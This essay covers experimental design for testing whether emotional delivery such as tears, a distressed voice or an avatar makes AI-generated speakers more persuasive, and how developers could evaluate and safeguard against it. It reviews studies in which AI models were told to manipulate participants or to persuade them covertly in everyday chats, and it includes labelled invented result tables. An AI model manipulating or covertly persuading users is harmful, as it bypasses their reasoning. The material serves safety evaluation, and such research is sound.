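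It is easy to calculate the sample size for the wrong effect. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, predicted an interaction but calculated the sample size needed to detect an effect within one group. They noticed the mistake only after collecting the data. The interaction just missed significance (*p* = 0.085), and they had to run a second experiment.

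### Asking about belief beforehand

The researchers can save a lot of money by asking participants about hay fever tablets before they watch the clip. Much of the variation in the final ratings comes from what people already thought, and the researchers can remove that part in the analysis. If the two ratings have a correlation of *r*, the required sample falls to 1 − *r*² of its original size. With *r* = 0.8, that is 36%, so the researchers need about 250 people per group instead of 700.

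Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six well-known political experiments with 13,163 US adults, randomly assigning some to answer the outcome question before the treatment as well as after it. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, asking beforehand cut the standard error by a median of 41%, about what a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers would produce. Across all six experiments, it also shrank the effects by an average of 20% (95% confidence interval 12% to 29%). Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, had found no such shrinkage, though with much smaller samples.

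The saving easily survives a 20% loss:

| What the study tests | Assumed size | Total sample | Total if asked beforehand | Same, if effects shrink by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed against neutral | 0.15 | 1,400 | 500 | 790 |
| Interaction, if tears work only for humans | 0.15 | 5,600 | 2,000 | 3,100 |
| Interaction, if synthetic tears work half as well | 0.075 | 22,000 | 8,000 | 12,600 |

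The figures in the last column may be optimistic for interactions. One of the six experiments measured an interaction, how much party cues divided Democrats and Republicans, and that effect shrank by 56%, 25% and 30% in the three samples.

Asking first could also change how people respond to this claim. People tend to find a claim truer when they meet it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In Calvillo and Smelter's first experiment, participants later judged headlines they had already rated for interest as more accurate than new ones (*d* = 0.33), with no detectable increase for headlines they had first rated for truth (*d* = 0.10). However, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that rating truth first prevents the effect only when people know the facts. Few people know whether hay fever tablets can damage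 hearing, so the early question might raise belief in every group.

An equal rise in every group would not affect the comparison between them. It would be a bigger problem if the question acted as an accuracy prompt and weakened the effect of the tears. The researchers could put unrelated questions between this one and the clip, as Jordan and colleagues advise, or replace it with a question about the safety of common medicines in general. The broader question would reveal less about the study's purpose but predict the final rating less well. If its correlation with that rating were 0.5, the study would need about 520 people per group.

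Showing each person both the neutral and the distressed clip can distort the estimated effect, as Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. Suppose the distressed clip makes the neutral one seem cold and lowers its rating by 4 points when the neutral clip comes second, while the neutral clip doesn't affect the distressed one. Averaging over both orders then overstates the effect of distress by half of that, or 2 points, more than half of the assumed effect.

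Researchers often test for such carryover and combine the data if they find none. Liu and Zhang added a fake carryover effect to real data from 453 people, and the usual test did not detect it. They still endorse the design when researchers can argue that carryover is equal in both orders. That argument would be hard to make for two clips of the same woman making the same claim, so each participant should see only one.

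### How many speakers

The calculations so far are for one actress and ignore differences between speakers. Another woman's tears might have twice the effect, or backfire. Suppose the effect of distress averages 0.15 across speakers, with a standard deviation of 0.15. That is another assumption, but in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, the effect of emotional wording varied between claims by at least as much, relative to its average. If the effects are normally distributed, about one speaker in six would be less believable when she cried.

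If *k* speakers each record a neutral and a distressed clip, and *n* people see each kind of delivery, then:

standard error = √(2/*n* + 0.15²/*k*)

Recruiting more people reduces only the first term. However many people take part, the second term alone leaves a standard error of 0.075 with four speakers and 0.03 with 25.

Four speakers are therefore too few. Rainey (2025), in *Power Rules*, gives the rule of thumb that an effect must be 2.5 times its standard error for 80% power. That is right for a one-sided test, but the two-sided test used here needs 2.8 times. With four speakers, an effect of 0.15 is at most twice its standard error, so power could not be much above 50%. It would be nearer 30% with a test that accounts for how imprecisely four speakers estimate the variation between speakers. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same kind of limit on power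 in studies where every participant responds to every stimulus.

Even with 25 speakers, 700 people per group would give less than 70% power. The formula gives about 1,000 per group to restore 80% power, but the true figure is slightly higher because the researchers have to estimate the variation from their 25 speakers.

Interactions are even harder to estimate precisely. If a performer's effect in the original footage were unrelated to her effect in synthetic form, 25 performers would leave a standard error of 0.042 in the interaction, however many participants took part. Reliably detecting an interaction of 0.075 would then require at least 63 performers. Generating each synthetic speaker from the same performance as the human clip should help, because a performance that moves people in one version will probably move them in the other, and that shared variation cancels out when the versions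 are compared.

Simonsohn (2025), however, argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten well-chosen stimuli (here, clips) can be more than enough, because researchers should aim to make sure that an effect occurs for the reason they have in mind. He also recommends plotting the effect of each stimulus. One study he reanalysed tested whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when the wrongdoing was intentional. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that readers found it more acceptable to reveal the deliberate cutting because they wanted to get the man help.

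His advice suits a study of why tears persuade. But to estimate how much tears add for generated speakers in general, the researchers need to sample speakers, and five to ten would leave the average too uncertain. They should still make the plot. With 1,000 people per group and 25 speakers, only 40 people see each version, so the estimates for individual speakers will scatter widely even if every speaker has the same effect. Simonsohn's plots show how much scatter to expect from chance.

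### The statistical model

An ordinary comparison of averages treats the speakers as fixed, as though nobody cared about any others. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend a mixed-effects model, which treats both the people and the stimuli as samples from larger populations. For person *i* watching speaker *j*, it could be:

belief = β₀ + β₁*D* + β₂*S* + β₃*DS* + β₄*B* + (*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*D* + *c*ⱼ*S* + *g*ⱼ*DS*) + *p*ᵢ + *e*

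*D* is ½ for a distressed clip and −½ for a neutral one, *S* is ½ for a synthetic speaker and −½ for a human one, and *B* is the belief rating before the clip. With this coding, β₁ is the average effect of distress and β₃ is the interaction. The terms in brackets allow each performer to be more or less believable in general (*a*ⱼ), to gain more or less from distress (*b*ⱼ) or from being synthetic (*c*ⱼ), and to have her own interaction (*g*ⱼ). The term *p*ᵢ is a person's general tendency to believe, and *e* is the remaining variation. If each person rates only one clip, the software cannot separate *p*ᵢ from *e*, but it can still estimate the effects. In R, the model is `lmer(belief ~ D*S + B + (D*S | performer))`.

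Leaving out the bracketed terms produces false positives. Suppose distress has no effect on average, but its effect varies between speakers as assumed above. With four speakers and 700 people per group, an ordinary comparison would be significant about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone who repeats the study should also film new speakers, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* advises, because using the same 25 faces could reproduce the same chance result.

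### Plans, attention and dropout

The researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical model before they collect data. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, many published interactions probably result from researchers trying several analyses. In its example, a researcher gets *p* = 0.14, then splits the sample by the age of the participants' fathers and gets *p* = 0.048.

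The researchers should also state in the plan which outcome matters most. If they test belief, attitude, sharing and perceived authenticity separately, and distress affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is up to about 19%. They can name belief as the main outcome and correct only the other three tests, or correct all four with Holm's method. This method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. To have 80% power for belief even at the strictest threshold, the simple comparison needs about 990 people per group instead of 700.

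Participants who ignore the clip dilute the measured effect. If a fifth of participants ignore it, an effect of 0.15 shrinks to 0.12, and the simple comparison needs about 1,090 people per group. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated 12 older experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic and found somewhat smaller effects, possibly because more online participants were inattentive. The choice of recruitment service matters too. Jordan and colleagues excluded people who failed at least two of six quality checks, which removed 38 participants recruited through Prolific and 681 recruited through Lucid.

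Attention checks belong before the clip, because removing people who fail a later one can undo the random assignment.

Dropout can cause the same problem. People who find a weeping mother unbearable to watch may leave, and they may be the ones she would have persuaded. Suppose 4% of the distressed group leave before rating their belief and nobody leaves the neutral group. Depending on what the missing people would have answered, the distressed group's average could fall anywhere in a 4-point range, which is wider than the assumed effect. The researchers should report dropout for every group and try to prevent it by warning everyone about upsetting content before assigning the clips.

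### Debriefing and follow-up

Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants that hay fever tablets do not cause deafness, that the mother was an actress or a generated figure, and why they were misled. Those who left early need the same message, and anyone who found the clip upsetting should know whom to contact. Telling people may not be enough, since Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake kept some of its influence even after a specific warning. The researchers should therefore measure belief again after the debriefing and compare it with belief before the clip. If belief is still higher, they should improve the correction before continuing the study.

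Debriefing makes it hard to tell whether the effect lasts. A second survey some weeks later would measure only what remains after the correction. That would help check that nobody has stopped taking their tablets, but it wouldn't show how long the effect of an uncorrected clip lasts. Postponing the debriefing would leave people with a false belief about medicine for weeks. A better solution is a separate study with a true but little-known health claim, which needs no correction. That study would need a larger sample, because only about half of the participants in the experiment with the whale avatar returned after two months. Keeping 700 people per group would mean starting with about 1,400 per group.

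### Three invented results

To claim that tears add nothing, the researchers need an equivalence test. They set limits beforehand at the smallest effect they would care about in either direction, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within them. If distress truly has no effect, limits of ±0.15 require about 760 people per group, and limits of ±0.075 require about 3,000.

The following results are invented. Each study has 25 performers and 5,600 participants, who report their belief beforehand. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the equivalence limits are ±3.75 points.

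**Invented result 1**

| Speaker | Neutral | Distressed | Effect of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.0 | 53.0 | +5.0 (3.1 to 6.9) |
| Synthetic | 47.0 | 47.5 | +0.5 (−1.4 to 2.4) |
| Interaction | | | −4.5 (−7.2 to −1.8) |

Here the researchers can conclude that distress made human speakers more believable and did less for synthetic ones. The 90% interval for the average effect of synthetic distress runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so they can also conclude that any such effect was smaller than 3.75 points. They can't explain why synthetic distress did less. Viewers may have discounted the tears because no real person shed them, or the software may have made the tears look less sad.

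**Invented result 2**

| Speaker | Neutral | Distressed | Effect of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 50.8 | +2.6 (0.7 to 4.5) |
| Synthetic | 47.4 | 48.9 | +1.5 (−0.4 to 3.4) |
| Interaction | | | −1.1 (−3.8 to 1.6) |

The effect is significant for human speakers and not for synthetic ones, but the interaction is not significant, so the researchers have no good evidence that the two effects differ. They also can't conclude that the effects are the same. The interaction passes the equivalence test, with a 90% interval from −3.4 to 1.2, but the test's limits were too wide. The interval includes a difference of 2.6 points, which would mean that synthetic tears added nothing. The data do support the claim that distress raised belief by about 2 points on average across both kinds of speaker.

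**Invented result 3**

| Speaker | Neutral | Distressed | Effect of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.3 | 48.5 | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.1) |
| Synthetic | 47.6 | 47.5 | −0.1 (−2.0 to 1.8) |
| Interaction | | | −0.3 (−3.0 to 2.4) |

Both effects pass the equivalence test, so if raters confirmed that the distressed clips looked distressed, the researchers can say that tears added little on average. But the table doesn't show how much the effect varies between speakers. Suppose the model estimates a standard deviation of 3.75 points. Then crying would raise belief by more than 3.75 points for about one speaker in six, and lower it by as much for another one in six. Simonsohn found this kind of variation in a study of whether people prefer partners who strike expansive poses. For Black partners, the average effect was about one percentage point, but the typical photographed person gained or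 lost nearly 13. Such variation matters because a propagandist can generate a hundred weeping mothers, test them all and use the most persuasive.

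## Adding face and voice to persuasion tests of generative models

Developers and researchers test the persuasiveness of AI models almost entirely in text. Some use benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that measure how often a model lies, flatters or applies pressure. Others have the model argue with a second model that plays the user. In the most informative tests, people chat with the model and researchers measure what they believe or do afterwards, but these participants also usually just type and read.

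Researchers sometimes leave out the face deliberately. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets spoke with a chatbot about subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living. The researchers gave the chatbot no avatar because people's social judgements about it would have added noise to their ratings of the conversation. A test of synthetic emotion has to measure the effect of those judgements.

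### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of whether its Gemini 3 Pro model could manipulate people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, and distinguish it from persuasion by facts and sound arguments.

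Participants first rated their belief from 0 to 100, for example how far they supported a policy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. In the first, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against the policy, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, they gave it a hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group instead turned over cards with one-sided arguments, so the experiments measure the model's effect beyond that of one-sided written arguments.

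Participants then rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

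The model was most effective in finance, where people who talked with it were more likely than card readers to strengthen their belief, switch sides and stake money. In public policy, they were more likely to change their beliefs and sign the petition, but not detectably more likely to donate. In health, the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and only the model told to manipulate people was better at getting them to switch sides. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

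Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model uses a given form of influence (its propensity) separately from how much that influence changes what people believe or do (its efficacy). They used a second language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy or got them to sign.

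Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects. But the result does not prove that the tactics were useless. Each policy group had roughly 1,100 people, and each person counted towards only one of the two belief measures (strengthening a belief or switching sides). If about half counted towards each, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than eight percentage points.

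Surprisingly, people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or made the person doubt their surroundings. But the researchers did not randomly assign which conversations contained appeals to fear. The model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective. The researchers also did not correct these correlations for multiple testing, and they revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

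Appealing to fear is also different from displaying it. A model can appeal to fear in a calm tone, for example by writing that someone's savings will vanish, and a voice can tremble while reading neutral text such as a bus timetable. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and named audio and video as subjects for future research. They also did not test models as tools for making propaganda, though most viewers would probably come across a clip of the weeping villager as propaganda.

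### Why delivery may add little

Several large experiments suggest that AI models persuade people mainly by giving them information. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* describes research with the UK government's AI Security Institute on nearly 77,000 people and 91,000 conversations. The density of checkable claims in the models' replies accounted for about half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between models, and model size mattered much less.

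*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models changed people's attitudes more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

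If the number of claims matters this much, a talking avatar could be at a disadvantage, because most people read faster than it would speak. The unrestricted models averaged 294 words per reply, which would take about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace. Restricting the models reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. Speech would be a milder restriction, since the restricted models took 92 seconds to send about 55 words, but an emotional voice might still have to make up for some lost information before it made the avatar more persuasive than text.

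How a model presents its arguments also seems to matter little if the arguments stay the same. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports two experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues with nearly 3,700 Americans. The model wrote a general paragraph, wrote one tailored to the reader, debated the participant, or interviewed them in a way meant to help them persuade themselves. Views shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was more persuasive than the general paragraph. The Oxford study did find conversation more persuasive than a fixed message, perhaps because its conversations could add facts.

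Direct tests of faces and voices have had mixed results. The avatars in the shopping experiment beat a text chatbot. But Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a study in which giving an agent a body made it feel more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. They also cite a study of Future You, a chatbot that plays the user's older self, in which the text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects.

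### What text experiments hold fixed

Information can explain half of the variation between models in the Oxford study because it differed from model to model. Every model communicated in text, so delivery could not have contributed to the variation, however much it matters elsewhere. Argyle's team chose AI persuaders partly to avoid the influence of delivery because, as Petrova explains, human persuaders might change their tone of voice or facial expression and so affect the results. Their experiments tested tailoring and conversation as forms of presentation, but not whether the speaker sounded upset.

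Information may also matter less when the goal is to make people act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a model would lead UK adults to sign real petitions. Its two experiments included 14,779 people. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter a name and an email address, which is a stricter test than asking whether they would sign. In the second experiment, talking to a model raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points.

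Across the strategies and models in each experiment, the effect on attitudes barely correlated with the effect on signing (*r* = 0.05 and 0.18). These correlations rest on only 15 and 8 conditions, so they could miss a moderate relationship, but they are a good reason to measure action directly. Emotion could still affect action, though a written strategy meant to arouse people's emotions did not stand out. Its effect on signing was between 16.2 and 20.6 points, while a strategy that combined all the others reached 23.7.

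Like the comparisons of video with transcripts, these experiments don't measure any advantage a crying face has in catching attention, because researchers pay participants to read everything the model writes.

### One conversation compared with eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a field experiment, shows how much the setting can change the results. The participants, 3,160 registered voters from three US states, used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

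The eight weeks of stealth moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Measured as support for a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it.

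The overall effect of a hidden persuader depends on how many people it reaches:

overall effect = increase in the share of people reached × average effect on those reached

The stealth instruction increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068, so the overall effect was 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.035. If a more engaging voice raised the 51 points to 75 without making the argument more convincing, the overall effect would rise to 0.051. A survey experiment in which everyone hears the argument would not detect this increase. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people spent more time each day with the engaging voice than with text.

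However, more time may not mean more persuasion. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but Velez and colleagues found no sign that the stealth chatbot persuaded them more. Brief remarks may be too weak. Sentences mentioning basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

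Emotional delivery could also make covert persuasion easier to notice. Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A chatbot that sounded distressed when discussing taxes would presumably arouse more suspicion. Researchers should therefore record whether people return to the chatbot, as well as what they believe.

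### An extended test

A developer testing a new model that can speak and control an avatar should use one script in the first stage. In it, the villager says the dam operator gave no warning and asks for a law requiring sirens below every dam. Participants read the script, hear it in a neutral or distressed voice, or watch a neutral or distressed avatar deliver it. A control group receives a message on an unrelated subject.

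The neutral avatar is needed because the distressed one adds both a face and the emotion on it.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Neutral voice − text | Modality effect of adding a voice |
| Distressed voice − neutral voice | Effect of emotion displayed in the voice |
| Neutral avatar − neutral voice | Modality effect of adding a face |
| Distressed avatar − neutral avatar | Effect of emotion displayed in the face and voice together |

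In the second stage, participants talk freely with the model. A model that generates words and voice together may choose sadder words when it sounds sad. One way to prevent this is to have one model write the reply and another read it aloud, as Moore and colleagues did in their audio condition. If the writing model receives no information about the voice, it cannot adapt its words to it. Participants may still answer a distressed speaker more gently, but any changes this causes later in the conversation are part of the effect of the distress.

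The developer should also test the complete system, with words and tone generated together, because that is what customers will use. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents a simple way to connect a commercial voice AI to an avatar, so the developer doesn't have to build everything from scratch for this test.

Next, the developer needs to know how often the model displays distress when nobody has asked it to. The developer could easily adapt DeepMind's design by instructing some models to sound upset, giving others only a persuasive goal, and giving the rest no such goal. The conversations should include people who disagree, people who try to leave, and the everyday requests studied in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026). Listeners who don't know the model's instructions should judge recordings rather than transcripts, because a transcript cannot show whether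 the voice shook.

Detecting rare behaviour requires many test conversations. If listeners hear no distress in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million voice conversations a day would produce about 3,000 displays of distress.

The developer should ask separately about the missing warning and support for the law, and then give people a real petition to sign or money to donate. Some participants should answer again a few weeks later. Waiting much longer may be pointless for an effect this small. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people five to ten months after they had argued with AI, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If a 3-point extra effect from tears faded at the same rate, it would shrink to less than half a point, and detecting that could take tens of thousands of people per group.

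Average effects may also hide larger ones among lonely or recently bereaved people, or among older people whom phone scammers target. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the contexts they did not study. Vulnerable people are hard to test ethically, because the experimenter would be looking for harm in those most likely to suffer it. A safer test would use a true claim and a harmless request, such as a small donation to a real charity, and check afterwards whether the clip had upset anyone. Comparing groups takes a large sample, so the developer should choose one or two groups beforehand.

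Researchers should also run the test in several countries. In DeepMind's study, rates of belief change or action differed in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US. People in different countries may also interpret an avatar's distress differently.

### Simulated participants

Testing on simulated people would be much cheaper than testing on real people. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI predictions with ratings from 673 Americans, who each rated two short Instagram videos for emotional arousal, dramatic impact and novelty. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni, two AI models that can process video, received each person's age, gender and other characteristics and predicted their ratings. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.14 against the people they were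 imitating, while pairs of people scored 0.29.

Low agreement about individuals would not matter much if the models could still predict the average difference between two clips. Gemini rated the videos lower than people did, averaging 2.66 out of 7 compared with 3.51, but this error would cancel out if it were equal for neutral and distressed clips. Other errors would affect the comparison. Qwen's ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, which could make a real effect look smaller. Both models understated a real difference between women and men and showed a false one between younger and older viewers, so they would be especially unreliable for finding vulnerable groups. Any model used instead of people to detect distress also needs checking against human ratings, since it may have similar biases.

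Moore and colleagues built a better simulator for written arguments. It breaks each message into claims, updates a network of connected beliefs, and has a language model write the reply. Another language model rated how human each one's conversations seemed, giving the new simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person about 65. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuader appeared best, so a developer could reach the wrong conclusion about its own model.

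Even the better simulator, in its current form, could not estimate the effect of the villager's tears. It takes only text, so the calm and tearful versions of a script would give it the same input. A researcher could give the tearful version a higher emotion score, but that would assume the effect the experiment was supposed to measure.

Simulated users can also distort measurements of a model's propensity to manipulate. In DeepMind's study, the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real people. Simulations are useful for finding confusing questions and software faults before the real experiment, but they cannot yet replace human participants.

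### What the law and company frameworks require

According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when this materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulation can apply even without intent to manipulate.

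An avatar that cries to make a lonely person hand over their savings could meet these conditions, but a three-point change in belief about dams would not be enough, because the ban concerns behaviour and serious harm. This is another reason for tests to measure behaviour.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for more testing. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the EU AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the Code must always assess. They must assess it before releasing a model, decide what level of risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

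Under the Code, assessments should also consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, other software into which a company or its customers may integrate the model. This seems to include voice or avatar software that customers are likely to connect to a text model. A material change in the model's capabilities or propensities is a reason for the company to review its safety framework early, and a much more expressive voice might count as such a change.

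The companies that follow the Code are still working out how to apply it to manipulation. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies' taskforce has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios. At the taskforce's next meeting, on July 17, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

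Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a severe risk in its framework. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for models with powerful manipulative capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). But its published test of Gemini 3 Pro provides no evidence about voice or video.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the revised version of its main safety framework, announced in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It had previously tracked persuasion and tested it in GPT-4o's voice. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*), since the framework covers only harms that meet a specific definition of severe. One critic told Fortune (2025) that dropping persuasion was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. An outside safety researcher found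 the decision reasonable and said that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release.

OpenAI now tracks the risk again, but in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three levels of risk for each of the other three, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

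The field experiment partly supports OpenAI's view, because only real use shows how often a model gets the chance to persuade anyone. But when OpenAI monitors that use, it can see what a user says but usually not what the user believes a week later, and it cannot follow a generated clip after someone posts it on another site. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. The auditors would need to listen to recordings of those answers, because the text would not show a sadder tone.

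### When a result should trigger safeguards

A developer should decide before testing how large an effect it will tolerate. Suppose the limit is 3.75 points on a 100-point belief scale. If distress adds 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5, the effect is statistically significant but below the limit. If distress adds 2 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.6, the effect is not significant, but the true value could be above the limit.

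The second result should worry the developer more. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, and developers could apply the same rule to manipulation. They would then have to recruit more participants or add safeguards, and could not benefit from running a study too small to detect an effect.

The limit should be lower for riskier requests. A small increase in support for dam sirens does little harm, but if a crying avatar persuaded an extra 1% of users to stop taking a medicine, that would be 10,000 people per million users. A large effect in a vulnerable group should trigger safeguards even if the average effect is below the limit.

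Tests should measure how often a model tries to manipulate users separately from how well the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their reasoning. On that view, a developer should correct an assistant that sobs when users disagree with it, even without proof that the sobbing persuades them. The developer doesn't need to correct a model for reading a sad story in a tearful voice when a child's parent asked for one.

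The appropriate safeguard depends on both measurements.

| | Distress adds little persuasion | Distress adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Model rarely displays it unasked | Keep monitoring | Restrict requests for distressed speakers in political, medical and financial appeals |
| Model often displays it unasked | Retrain the model to stop | Retrain the model and restrict such requests before release |
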